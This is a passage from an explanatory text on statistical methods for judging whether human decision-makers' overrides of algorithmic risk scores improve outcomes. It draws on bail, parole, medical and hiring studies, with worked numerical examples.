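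The researchers looked at the share of unenrolled patients who didn't need the programme. On this measure the algorithm alone did worse than doctors using it, and the range for the difference excluded zero for every group except White patients under 65. The algorithm alone also had a higher expected loss when turning away a sick patient was counted as ten times as bad as enrolling a healthy one. When the researchers bounded the two policies separately, most of the ranges for the difference included zero, so they would have learned much less without the cancellation.

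This comes close to showing that overrides helped, but the researchers warn against treating the results as conclusive. They used synthetic data that preserves only the averages of the original variables and how they vary together. Another limit is that the algorithm predicted how much patients would cost rather than how ill they were. Doctors may have improved on it simply by considering the patient's health, which would require no private information.

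### Mistakes that private information can't excuse

Sensitivity analysis shows how good a judge's private information would have to be for the overrides to help. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, asks whether any private information, however good, could explain a judge's decisions.

The test uses a simple model of a competent judge, who estimates each defendant's risk from the file and anything else that comes up in court, then releases people below some cut-off and jails people above it. The cut-off can depend on certain recorded facts, such as age, because the judge may think jail is worse for the young. The researcher has to list those facts in advance. All other facts can affect only the judge's estimate of risk.

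If the judge's estimates are accurate, everyone the judge releases has a risk at or below the cut-off, and everyone the judge jails has a risk at or above it. The same must be true of averages. So among defendants with the same listed facts,

misconduct rate of released people in any group ≤ cut-off ≤ misconduct rate of jailed people in any group.

We can't observe the rate on the right, but we may have an upper limit for it. Suppose 45% of released young defendants with long records missed court, and at most 30% of jailed young defendants with short records would have missed it if released. The cut-off would then have to be at least 45% and at most 30%, which is impossible. Whatever anyone said in court, the judge could have reduced missed court dates by jailing some of the first group and releasing the same number of the second.

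Rambachan proves that the test needs both a restriction on which recorded facts can affect the judge's cut-off and an upper limit on how many jailed people would have missed court. If the cut-off can depend on every recorded fact, some set of values will almost always explain the judge's choices. The test also can never find a mistake if every jailed person might have missed court, because the judge might have known exactly who would. Worst-case bounds allow that possibility, so the upper limit has to be based on other evidence or assumptions.

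In New York City, Rambachan took it from the records of more lenient judges. The study covers the 25 judges who heard the most cases between 2008 and 2013, each with at least 5,000. Reducing every fact on file to a yes or no would still leave 134,062 combinations, with about four cases in each. Rambachan therefore sorted defendants into ten levels of predicted risk, using a model built from the outcomes of people whom other judges had released. A 2022 draft of the paper gives the following results, corrected for testing many judges at once.

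| Recorded facts that could affect the judge's cut-off | Judges who failed the test, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Race | 6 |
| Race and age | 5 |
| Race and whether the charge was a felony | 8 |

Courthouse News quotes the published paper's estimate that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes. In the draft, that figure means at least five of these 25 busy judges, not a fifth of all judges in the city. It is a minimum because a judge can make many mistakes without failing the test. Letting more facts affect the cut-off should mean fewer judges fail, yet the count rises to eight in the last row. The most likely reason is that sorting defendants separately by type of charge exposed mistakes that a coarser sorting had hidden.

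The judges who failed reacted too little to differences in risk. Suppose one group of defendants has an 80% risk and another has a 20% risk, but the judge acts as if the risks were about 67% and 33%. The judge ranks the groups correctly but treats them as more alike than they are. Most of the detectable mistakes involved defendants with very high or very low predicted risk.

This pattern matters for deciding where to allow overrides. Rambachan estimates that replacing the judges who failed with an algorithm, only in cases at those extremes, would do at least as well as the judges, and sometimes up to 20% better, on a worst-case score that combines missed court dates with detention. Replacing those judges in all their cases could make the score up to 25% worse, depending on the weight given to each part.

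Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, describe how a judge could fail the test without misjudging anyone's risk. The judge might knowingly release riskier defendants to keep them with their children, and the data don't record family circumstances. A failed test therefore means that either the judge's predictions are wrong or the researcher's list of relevant values is incomplete.

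The New York study tests how judges use the file, not how they respond to a recommendation, but we can adapt it by grouping defendants by the AI's advice. In the earlier example, 30% of the people released against advice offended. The judge would fail if evidence showed that at most 22.5% of those jailed against advice would have offended, and would pass if that upper limit were 30% or more. The turning point is again 24 of the 80 people jailed against advice, but a failure now shows more than before, because it means that no cut-off could justify the judge's choices.

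The advice itself might change the judge's cut-off, for instance because the judge fears blame for ignoring it, but that wouldn't excuse a failure. A judge who fears blame will release people against advice only if they seem especially safe, and jail people against advice only if they seem especially dangerous. This should make the first group less risky than the second, but in a failing judge's record the first group is riskier.

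### Advice that is wrong whatever the missing outcomes

The recommendation can be at fault too. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* examines when we can prove that an algorithm needs replacing even though many outcomes are missing. This matters under US employment law, where an employer may have to abandon a selection method if another would serve its purposes just as well with less harm to a protected group.

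The paper compares algorithms by their error rates in two groups and by the gap between those rates. An algorithm is on the *fairness-accuracy frontier* if no other algorithm is at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one. Missing outcomes make it hard to locate both the algorithm and the frontier. The analyst must fill in those outcomes the same way for both, as Guerdan and colleagues do when comparing two policies.

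Suppose that, in one of two groups, an AI advises releasing 100 people with one kind of file and jailing 100 with another. Judges released 70 of the first kind and 60 of them offended, so between 60 and 90 of the 100 would offend if all were released. Judges released 80 of the second kind and 10 of them offended, so between 10 and 30 would. Reversing the AI's advice for both kinds would therefore reduce its errors whatever the missing outcomes were, and it would still advise jailing 100 people. If we can make a similar swap in the other group, the new algorithm is more accurate for both groups and no less fair.

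The paper derives a general condition for finding such an improvement. The condition requires no assumption about why outcomes are missing when accuracy is measured by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by whether each group receives the same share of favourable decisions. For other measures, the paper assumes unconfoundedness and overlap. It does not apply the methods to real data.

Proving that the advice was bad doesn't prove that the overrides were good. In the example, judges jailed 30 people of the first kind against the AI's advice. At least 60 people of that kind would offend, but all 60 could be among the 70 whom the judges released. So the 30 might not have offended, even though the AI was wrong to advise releasing everyone with that kind of file.

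### Does the human know something the AI doesn't?

All these methods allow for private information without checking whether the human has any. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, test for it directly. Their starting assumption is that once we know the AI's inputs, the human's decision tells us nothing more about the outcome. They then look for evidence against this:

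1. Find pairs of cases in which the AI's inputs are the same, or nearly so.
2. Count how often the human's decisions match the outcomes.
3. Toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the two decisions, and count again.
4. Repeat the swapping many times.

If the human knows nothing the AI doesn't, swapping decisions between identical cases should not change, on average, how well the decisions fit the outcomes. If the real decisions fit better than nearly all the shuffled ones, the human was probably using information the AI didn't have.

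Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. A standard score uses nine facts, such as blood pressure and pulse, to estimate who needs hospital care. The researchers counted an admission as right if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. For patients sent home, they also counted a return to hospital within 30 days as a bad outcome.

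| Rule | Patients admitted | Decisions that were right | Patients with a bad outcome who were admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Admit if the score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

The doctors were less accurate than the score. But in 44 of 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs to the score, the doctors admitted one patient and discharged the other, and exactly one of the two had a bad outcome. In 42 of those 44 pairs, the doctors had admitted the one with the bad outcome. This would almost never happen by chance. The doctors could have known, for example, that a patient was taking blood thinners, which make bleeding worse but are not an input to the score.

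The doctors may therefore have had useful information and still made too many needless admissions. A hospital that looked only at accuracy might forbid doctors to override the score and so lose what they know. It could do better by asking doctors what the score missed and combining their answers with the score.

The figure of 42 out of 44 may overstate how much the doctors knew. If an admitted patient has urgent treatment in hospital, that counts as a bad outcome, while a similar patient sent home is counted only if they die or come back. Admission itself can therefore create some of the match between decisions and outcomes. Alur and colleagues argue that this problem is much smaller in their data than usual, because a specialist rather than the emergency doctor normally decides on the urgent treatment. They acknowledge that their method doesn't account for decisions that change outcomes.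 The method also can't be used on harsh overrides at bail, where one person in each pair would be in jail and have no outcome to compare.

Two X-rays are rarely identical, so *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) uses groups of cases that algorithms can't tell apart. Within such a group, no model of a chosen type can predict the outcome much better than a single estimate for everyone. If a doctor's opinion still predicts who is ill, it adds information that those models miss. Suppose half the patients in a group are ill and a doctor's yes-or-no opinion is right 70% of the time. The best single estimate is 50%, with an average squared error of 0.25. Using the doctor's opinion reduces the error to 0.21.

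In a test on chest X-rays for collapsed lungs, doctors' opinions improved on the algorithms for groups containing nearly 30% of patients, even though the doctors did no better overall. A hospital could use such results to decide in advance which overrides to encourage. But the method needs outcomes that the decision neither changes nor hides. The decision doesn't change whether a patient has a collapsed lung, but a missed case stays hidden if nobody checks the patients who appear well.

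### Agreement as a substitute for outcomes

Where outcomes are missing, another option is to trust the experts when they agree. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, developed a way to do this for a child-abuse hotline, where call workers decide which reports a social worker should investigate. The hotline's algorithm predicted whether the authorities would later remove a child from home. That outcome is missing when nobody investigates, and it doesn't count children who are at risk but whose families need another kind of help.

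Only one worker handles each call, so the researchers couldn't measure agreement directly. They trained a model to predict workers' decisions and looked for calls where it was confident. They also estimated how much each prediction depended on any one worker's past decisions. If a confident prediction didn't depend heavily on one or two workers, they inferred that most workers would have made the same choice. For those calls they trained the algorithm on the worker's decision, and for the rest they used the recorded outcome.

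The combined approach was better at identifying high-risk cases that the removal outcome had missed. It can also supply labels where overlap fails completely, because workers often all agree on the calls they never investigate.

The method assumes that experts who agree are right, and De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that the data alone can't confirm this. They suggest checking whether the agreed decisions affect some demographic groups more than others, but accept that the check isn't conclusive. A difference could reflect bias or a real difference in need, and equal treatment on average wouldn't rule out a mistake that all the experts make.

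The assumption is especially risky for overrides. If every judge in a court jails homeless defendants whom the AI advises releasing, the method will record each of them as someone who would have offended. All the overrides will count as correct, and an AI trained on these labels will start recommending jail for such defendants too. Hell Gate's *NYC Judges Have a Tool to Help Them Rule on Pretrial Detention* discusses a study that found New York judges more likely to ignore a recommendation to release when the defendant was Black. If most judges do this, the labels could record a shared prejudice as if it were expert knowledge.

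## What can be learned by comparing people who decide similar cases?

If a court allocates cases by rota, which judge a defendant gets has nothing to do with the defendant, so strict and lenient judges see much the same mix of people. Economists call this quasi-random assignment because it works like a lottery, though none is held. The lenient judge releases some people of the kind the strict judge jails, and their records show how such people behave when free.

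Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 similar cases. The strict judge releases 800 people, and 96 of them (12%) offend. The lenient judge releases 900, and 117 (13%) offend. The lenient judge's 100 extra releases came with 21 extra offences. If the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, plus 100 more, those 100 people have a 21% risk of offending. This holds even if the strict judge would have jailed them for something that isn't in the file, such as a remark in court, because people who make such remarks come before both judges equally often.

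Kleinberg and colleagues used this idea in their 2018 study of bail decisions. They began with the people whom lenient judges had released, and had an algorithm choose which of them to jail until its release rate matched that of a stricter group of judges. Everyone the algorithm left free had a recorded outcome, so the researchers could compare its choices with the strict judges' choices without guessing. They concluded that an algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, without jailing more people. But this method can't show what would happen if the algorithm released someone the lenient judges had jailed.

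The calculation with two judges also needs a strong assumption, which economists call monotonicity. All judges must rank defendants in the same order and differ only in the cutoff they use. That can't be true if some judges are better than others at spotting risk, and a study of overrides has to find out whether they are.

### A judge who releases everyone

If one judge released every defendant the AI advised releasing, no outcomes would be missing from that judge's cases. Because those cases would be typical of the court's, they would show how often such defendants offend in general. Few courts have a judge like this, so Angelova and colleagues use the records of real judges to estimate the record such a judge would have. They plot the share of defendants each judge releases against the misconduct rate among those released, fit a line, and extend it to a release rate of 100%.

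In the earlier example, the AI advised releasing 800 of 1,000 defendants, and the judge jailed 80 of those 800. Suppose two other judges in the same court hear similar cases. The table covers only defendants whom the AI advised releasing.

| Judge | Share released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter colleague | 85% | 14.5% |
| Judge in the example | 90% | 15% |
| More lenient colleague | 95% | 15.5% |
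| Projected, if everyone were free | 100% | 16% |

If 16% of the 800 people would offend, there are 128 offenders. The judge released 108 of them, so u, the number of offenders among the 80 people jailed against the AI's advice, is 20. The misconduct rate is then 16% for the AI and 16.5% for the judge. The overrides raise the rate slightly because the judge released 24 offenders against the AI's advice and jailed only 20 against it.

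Filling in the 15% rate of the people this judge released gave u = 12. With the new estimate, the judge gets credit for jailing people who were riskier than those released, at 25% against 15%. The estimate also measures the error from using only released people's outcomes, which Angelova and colleagues call selection bias. In this example, the error is 16% − 15%, or one percentage point.

The verdict on the overrides still depends on people whom even the most lenient judge jailed. Out of 800 defendants, that judge would release 760, of whom about 118 would offend. If the straight line holds, about 10 of the other 40, or 26%, would offend. If more than 36% of them would offend, u would be more than 24 and the overrides would have helped. Even a lenient judge thought these 40 people dangerous, so the line could plausibly bend upwards at the end.

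If we assume nothing about the last 40, between 0 and 40 of them would offend, so u is between about 10 and 50. That range is half as wide as the worst-case range of 0 to 80, but it doesn't settle the question. A judge who released 99% of the group would narrow the range to a width of 8 people.

### How the bail study works

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 bail cases between October 2016 and March 2020. Sixty-two judges worked in shifts to cover the court day and night. The researchers adjusted for the shift and the time, since people brought in on a Saturday night may differ from those brought in on a weekday morning. They found no sign that judges working the same shift received different kinds of defendants.

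Judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases overall (12% when it advised release and 54% when it advised detention).

The study compares each judge with the algorithm in three steps:

1. Choose a cut-off on the risk score and look only at defendants at or below it. Use the line across judges to estimate how many would offend if all of them were free.
2. Repeat this for nine cut-offs, which correspond to releasing anything from just under 70% of defendants to all of them. Joining the nine estimates gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at any release rate in that range.
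3. Subtract the algorithm's rate at the judge's own release rate from the judge's actual rate.

For judge j, the result is

ΔM = M(j) − M(s(j)),

where M(j) is the misconduct rate among people the judge released, and M(s(j)) is the rate if the algorithm had released the same share. A positive figure means the judge did worse. A judge who only wants a different threshold scores zero.

This approach assumes only that the average relationship between release and misconduct across all judges would still hold if every defendant were released. It doesn't need monotonicity, which the data suggest would have been a bad assumption. Misconduct was no higher among lenient judges, and judges with similar release rates had quite different results. If all judges had ranked defendants alike, those who released more people would have released riskier defendants and seen more misconduct.

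### Correcting for luck

A judge can look better or worse than the algorithm by chance. The study includes judges with as few as 100 cases. If such a judge releases 83 people, each with a 15% risk, chance alone will typically move the observed rate by about 4 percentage points. The number of the 62 judges who fell above the algorithm's line would therefore partly reflect chance.

Angelova and colleagues use a statistical correction that treats each judge's score as the true difference plus noise of a known size. They assume that the true differences follow a bell curve and estimate its centre and width from all the judges together. They then calculate the probability that each judge is worse than the algorithm, and average those probabilities.

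Suppose judges do worse than the algorithm by a true average of 2.4 points, with a typical spread of 2 points between judges. If one judge appears to beat the algorithm by 1 point over 100 cases, that judge is still about 83% likely to be worse than the algorithm, because 100 cases are weak evidence against a strong general pattern. If the judge has the same score over 2,000 cases, the probability falls to about 29%.

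The correction considerably raises the estimated share of judges who do worse. It also means the study can't be used to rank individual judges. Angelova and colleagues say the results for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to identify which ones are good, although they can estimate how many are.

### What the bail study found

The estimated average rise in misconduct is 2.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.5 points. The standard error measures how much chance could have affected the estimate, and the true value usually lies within two standard errors of it. The researchers calculate that letting the algorithm decide would prevent about 300 cases of misconduct a year.

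An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did worse than releasing people at random. Random release gives the same misconduct rate as releasing everyone, estimated in the study at 14.7%. Among the people judges released, the rate was 15.9%. Releasing everyone would therefore lower the misconduct rate but add roughly 580 offenders over the study period, because about 6,500 more people would be free.

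These figures are from the 2023 working paper. The abstract of Angelova and colleagues' 2025 article in the *Review of Economic Studies* reports the same 90% and 10% figures, and the same finding that most judges' overrides are no better than random.

With worst-case bounds alone, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0%, if every jailed defendant would have offended, to 98%, if none would have. Nearly all of the study's conclusions therefore depend on comparing judges and extrapolating from those comparisons.

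The researchers reran the analysis in many ways. The first finding is much sturdier than the second.

| Version of the analysis | Judges worse than the algorithm | Judges worse than random release |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 90% | 69% |
| Curve fitted in place of a straight line | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for shifts | 97% | 41% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
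| New arrests for violence only | 94% | 92% |
| Defendants aged 25 or younger | 84% | 30% |
| Non-white defendants | 80% | 44% |

At least three-quarters of judges do worse than the algorithm in every row, but the share who do worse than random release ranges from 20% to 92%. In the main analysis that share is 69%, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. The claim that most judges could improve by releasing defendants at random is therefore much less certain than the claim that most would improve by following the algorithm's advice.

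Some judges seem to be consistently better than others. Judges who performed better in the earlier half of their cases also tended to perform better in the later half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for noise.

### How the better judges differed

Angelova and colleagues divided the 62 judges into a "high-skill" and a "low-skill" group. The labels are a little misleading, because a judge counts as high-skill unless there is at least a 90% probability that he or she does worse than the algorithm. A judge who is 85% likely to be worse is still in the high-skill group. That group heard about a fifth of the cases, and its misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above. Some of that gap is probably luck, since the researchers used the same cases to sort the judges and to compare the groups.

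The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and, judging by the algorithm's inputs, for similar kinds of defendants. Experience, sex, race, party and legal training made no clear difference to which group someone was in. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but the researchers tested eight characteristics, so one could easily stand out by chance.

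The difference seems to lie in how judges use private information. For each group, the researchers trained a model to imitate the judges' decisions from only the facts the algorithm uses, so the model couldn't reflect anything else the judges responded to. Low-skill judges did worse than their model and high-skill judges did better, so whatever else the high-skill judges were responding to must have helped.

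Some of the information that misled low-skill judges was in the reports they received. They were 9 percentage points less likely to release defendants with an out-of-state address than similar defendants without one, although such an address does little to predict risk. For high-skill judges, the gap was 3 points. Low-skill judges also reacted to cases in which the defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Over the four shifts after such a case, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 points, with no clear change in misconduct. High-skill judges barely reacted, though the difference between the groups was just short of statistical significance.

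In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the high-skill judges gave less weight to race and more to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. They were also 13 points more likely than low-skill judges to order supervision before trial and 9 points more likely to order treatment or other conditions for drugs and alcohol, while low-skill judges were 10 points more likely to set cash bail.

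These release conditions complicate the conclusion. The method assumes that each defendant's outcome if released, Y(0), is the same under every judge. But if treatment helps defendants stay out of trouble, those released by a judge who orders it will have a low misconduct rate even if the judge is no better at predicting who is dangerous. Some of the best judges may be good at choosing conditions that help defendants. That would still be a reason to let them override, but it isn't the skill the study was designed to measure.

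### How far can we trust the result?

Among defendants whom the algorithm advised releasing, the straight line gives a misconduct rate of 13.8% if all were released. This allows a rough estimate of how those jailed against advice would have behaved. Judges released 28,208 people in this group, of whom about 14.4% committed misconduct, and jailed 3,784. For the whole group to have a 13.8% rate, only about 9% of those jailed would have committed misconduct if released. Among the 3,142 people whom judges released when the algorithm advised jail, about 29% did. On these figures, the judges jailed fairly safe people and released risky ones in their place.

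The 9% looks too low. People jailed against advice averaged nearly 13 previous arrests, compared with 7 for people released as advised. They could be the safer group only if judges did worse than chance at choosing whom to jail. Even more strangely, the alternative curve that the researchers fitted implies that fewer than 1% would have offended.

A small error in the line greatly changes the estimate for the people in jail, because they are a small part of the group. Raising the estimated rate at full release by one point, from 13.8% to 14.8%, raises the estimated rate among those jailed by more than eight points from 9%. If the line were too low by two standard errors, about 23% of those jailed would have offended, which is more believable than 9% but still below the 29% at which the overrides would break even. Breaking even would require a rate at full release of about 16.2%, three standard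 errors above the estimate. So the judges' overrides probably did increase misconduct, but perhaps by less than 2.4 points.

The projection is most reliable where some judge releases almost everyone. Release rates in this court ran from just above 70% to over 95%, and at the lower risk scores there was usually a judge who released every defendant. The researchers also tried extending the line only as far as the most lenient judge and using worst-case bounds for the remaining defendants. Between 87% and 90% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The method would be much less informative in a court where every judge jails a third of defendants.

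**A single objective.** Judges who consider only the risk of misconduct, as the law requires, might still care more about some offences than others. But the result hardly changes when the researchers weight offences by their cost to society, with 91% of judges doing worse than the algorithm. A concern for racial equality doesn't seem to explain the result either. Only about a third of judges had a smaller gap than the algorithm between the release rates of white and non-white defendants with the same chance of misconduct, and the more accurate judges tended to have smaller gaps.

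Judges may also want to avoid blame, as Albright argues from the Kentucky evidence. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that, just before an election, judges more often follow advice to detain. The study measures the quality of judges' decisions, which may be worse than their predictions if they fear blame.

Cash bail makes it harder to tell which releases were overrides. Judges had set cash bail for 82% of the defendants released against the algorithm's advice, so these releases depended partly on whether the defendants could find the money. A judge who set a high amount may have meant to follow the advice and keep the defendant in jail, but if a relative paid, the data show a lenient override. Angelova and colleagues found that low-skill judges did particularly badly when they set cash bail. Some of that poor performance may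 be due to the bail system, which makes release depend on people's savings.

The result may not carry over to other courts. These judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. Prosecutors rarely attended and public defenders said little. A judge who questions defendants or listens to their lawyers could learn more than the report contains. The Dane County trial, covered in the next section, points to the opposite result.

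### When the decision changes the outcome

In bail decisions, the only unknown is what people would do if released. But in many overrides, the person could succeed or fail under either option. Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied one such case, parole supervision in Georgia, in *Striking a Balance*.

An algorithm gave each parolee a score from 1 to 10. It recommended standard supervision for scores up to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8, and specialized supervision for 9 and 10. Parole officers could choose a stricter or milder level. The researchers looked at 8,352 people with scores next to a cut-off (5, 6, 8 or 9), reasoning that someone who scores 5 is much like someone who scores 6.

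| Officer's decision | Parolees | Arrested again within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the algorithm | 6,157 | 62% |
| Stricter than advised (harsh override) | 1,254 | 55% |
| Milder than advised (lenient override) | 941 | 63% |

After adjusting for various recorded facts, harsh overrides were associated with a reoffending rate 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points lower. Lenient overrides made no significant difference. Assamidanov and Powell conclude that officers were good at picking out people who would benefit from stricter supervision.

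The lower arrest rate can't show that officers predicted better than the algorithm. An officer who orders stricter supervision presumably thinks the person is more likely to reoffend than the score predicts. If the officers were right and stricter supervision had no effect, the people they chose would have been arrested more often than the rest. They were arrested less often, so either the supervision reduced arrests or the officers picked people who were safer to begin with.

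Suppose stricter supervision reduces reoffending by 7 points for everybody. An officer who chose people for it at random would then get the same result as the officers in Georgia. That would mean the cut-offs are too high and more people should have strict supervision, which is a reason to change the algorithm's advice for everyone. To credit the officers with choosing well, we'd need to know that supervision helped the people they chose more than it would have helped others with the same score.

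Assamidanov and Powell recognise that officers don't choose at random. They argue that officers pick riskier people, so their estimate is cautious and the true benefit of supervision must be larger. But they assume that the officers judged risk correctly. The people the officers chose had more arrests for violence, but they were also slightly older and had fewer arrests for drug and property crimes. Officers may have been responding to how serious a new crime would be. The study counts any arrest for a felony or misdemeanour, and a person with one violent conviction might be less likely to be arrested again than a habitual shoplifter.

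The study describes the assignment of officers to parolees as random, which could have solved this problem. If some officers often order stricter supervision, others rarely do, and both groups receive similar parolees, comparing all the parolees assigned to each group would show what the extra supervision achieves. The main analysis instead compares parolees who received an override with those who didn't. Random assignment of officers doesn't make those two groups alike, since each officer still chooses whom to treat more strictly. Comparing parolees close to a cut-off doesn't help either, because an officer has reasons for treating two parolees with the same score of 5 differently.

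The smallest estimate, 5.2 points, comes from an analysis that also adjusts for what happened during supervision, including drug tests and attendance at programmes. Stricter supervision may change these, so adjusting for them could remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

The lenient overrides are harder to explain as a simple effect of supervision. If strict supervision generally reduces reoffending by 5 to 8 points, relaxing it should have raised reoffending by about as much, but it didn't. Officers may have known which people would do just as well without strict supervision. Or they may have known which people were lower risk to begin with, and that lower risk offset the effect of relaxing supervision. Either would be useful private information. The study's results are consistent with both explanations, and also with supervision mattering less than the harsh overrides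 suggest.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Comparing decision-makers can also be informative when cases aren't assigned by rota, though it requires stronger assumptions. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, and encouraged but did not require managers to use it.

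Turnover was the firms' main worry. Half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, and the firms spent several weeks training each one. The test helped, since workers hired after the firms introduced it stayed about 25% longer.

The researchers then looked at 445 managers who hired about 91,000 people with the test available. They count an "exception" each time a manager hires a yellow applicant while a green one goes unhired, or a red applicant while a green or yellow one does. Because managers have different applicants to choose from, the study divides the number of exceptions by the most a manager could have made:

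exception rate = [yellows hired × greens not hired + reds hired × (greens + yellows not hired)] / maximum possible.

For example, suppose a manager has 10 green and 10 yellow applicants for four jobs, and hires three greens and one yellow. The yellow is hired over seven greens, which makes 7 exceptions. The maximum is 40, from hiring four yellows, so the exception rate is 17.5%. The average in the study was 22%.

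Nobody knows how long the rejected green applicants would have stayed, so the study can't show whether any single exception was a mistake. Instead, it compares managers who make exceptions at different rates. If managers overrule the test only when they have good private information, those who do so more often should hire better workers. But even among managers at the same location, those with higher exception rates hired people who left sooner. There was no sign that these workers made up for it by being more productive while they stayed.

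Hoffman and colleagues note that they could see who was hired but not who had been offered a job. If the seven green applicants in the example had all turned the job down, the manager would have followed the test exactly and still have an exception rate of 17.5%. An unattractive workplace could therefore have many apparent exceptions and high turnover without any bad judgment by its managers. Comparing managers at the same location removes much of this problem, but one manager may still hire for a less popular shift. The method also requires different managers to see equally good green applicants, and there is no rota to ensure this.

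Even perfect data showing that managers who make more exceptions get worse results wouldn't show that firms should ban exceptions. Suppose workers would stay 100 days on average if managers always followed the test. One manager makes a few well-chosen exceptions, and the workers stay 105 days. Another makes the same good exceptions and some careless ones, and the workers stay 103 days. The second manager does worse than the first, but both do better than the test alone. Limiting exceptions would therefore help the firm, but banning them would bring the average back down to 100 days. Hoffman and colleagues draw the narrower conclusion that managers overrule the test partly because of bias or error, and not only because they are better informed.

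Angelova and colleagues found no significant relationship between how often a bail judge overrode the algorithm and how well the judge did. That gives a court or hospital reason not to assume, from the hiring result, that anyone who overrides often is a poor decision-maker.

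## What does randomizing the recommendation reveal?

Comparisons between judges depend on a guess about the people whom even the most lenient judges jailed. A court can avoid that guess by having the AI score every case but showing the judge its advice only in some, chosen at random. Ben-Michael and colleagues used this design in Dane County, where a court official chooses between a signature bond and cash bail at a defendant's first hearing. The judge still decides every case, so a court can run such a trial even where the law doesn't allow a computer to decide.

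### Why the missing outcomes cancel

Suppose the court hides the advice in 1,000 cases and shows it in another 1,000.

| | Advice hidden | Advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Released and offended | 140 | 132 |
| Released and did not offend | 640 | 668 |
| Cash bail, so behaviour if released is unknown | 220 | 200 |

The false negatives, people whom the judge released and who then offended, fall by 8. The false positives are harder to count, because they are among the people given cash bail and nobody can identify them.

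But the coin makes the two groups alike, so on average each contains the same number, N, of people who would not offend if released. The judge either released these people, which makes them true negatives, or gave them cash bail, which makes them false positives. So there are N − 640 false positives without the advice and N − 668 with it. N cancels when we subtract, so the advice reduces false positives by 28. Total errors fall by 8 + 28 = 36.

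We still don't know how many errors the judge made in either group. N is at least 668, because that many people in one group were released and did not offend, and at most 860, because 140 people in the other group offended. The judge therefore made between 168 and 360 errors without the advice and between 132 and 324 with it. These ranges mostly overlap, but for every possible value of N, the judge made 36 fewer errors with the advice.

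If a false positive costs ℓ times as much as a false negative, the general rule is

change in loss = change in false negatives − ℓ × change in true negatives.

In the example, the change is −8 − 28ℓ, so the advice helps whatever the value of ℓ. If, with the advice, 148 of the released people had offended instead of 132, the change would be 8 − 28ℓ, and the advice would help only if ℓ were above about 0.29.

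The calculation requires no assumptions about why judges decide as they do. A judge may respond to a defendant's remark, a lawyer's argument or a football result. These influences are equally likely whether or not the judge sees the advice, because a coin toss determines who sees it. The method therefore avoids the problem that reweighting has when judges act on private information.

The coin makes the groups alike only on average. With 1,000 cases in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 3.2 percentage points, so luck could easily produce a fall of 3.6 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of that size, the court would need about 6,300 cases in each group, or somewhat fewer if researchers adjusted for recorded facts.

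### What the coin can't guarantee

N cancels only if the advice affects defendants' behaviour solely through the judge's choice between release and bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues call this single-blinding, and note that it fails if the judge tells a defendant about the recommendation and this changes how the defendant behaves. Dane County officials did sometimes mention the tool in court. PBS Wisconsin describes a hearing where the official told a defendant, "I'll order a signature bond and go along with the Public Safety Assessment." A remark like that probably changes few people's behaviour.

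Supervision is a bigger worry. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that the tool also recommended how closely to supervise a released defendant. Officials could impose monitoring, drug tests or stay-away orders, and Ben-Michael and colleagues leave these conditions out of their analysis. Suppose the advice leads officials to order more check-ins, and these prevent misconduct by ten released people. False negatives fall by ten and true negatives rise by ten, so the formula with ℓ = 1 gives 20 fewer errors, even though the judge has become no better at choosing whom to release.

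Griffin and colleagues explain that prosecutors and defence attorneys had access to the tool's output in the same hearings as the official. Lawyers on either side could quote the score when it helped their case. The trial therefore measures the effect of giving the tool to everyone in the courtroom, which a county considering it would want to know, but doesn't isolate how a judge alone responds to advice.

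The PSA counts nine facts, and an official who sees its output in half of all hearings could also learn the pattern and apply it in the other half. This spillover would make the two groups look more alike than if some officials never saw the tool, so the trial would understate the tool's effect, good or bad. Ben-Michael and colleagues analyse only first arrests to make spillovers less likely. This keeps a defendant's earlier hearing from affecting a later one, but officials could still learn the formula.

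### What happened in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the full trial. They describe the results as an illustration of the method, not as the trial's final findings.

| Tool's advice | Judge's decision | Advice hidden (943 cases) | Advice shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 | 70 |
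| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |

Judges agreed with the advice somewhat more often when they saw it, but they gave signature bonds to 705 people both in the group with advice and in the group without it. The advice mainly changed which people they released, so it could reduce errors only if the 705 people released with the advice offended less than the 705 released without it.

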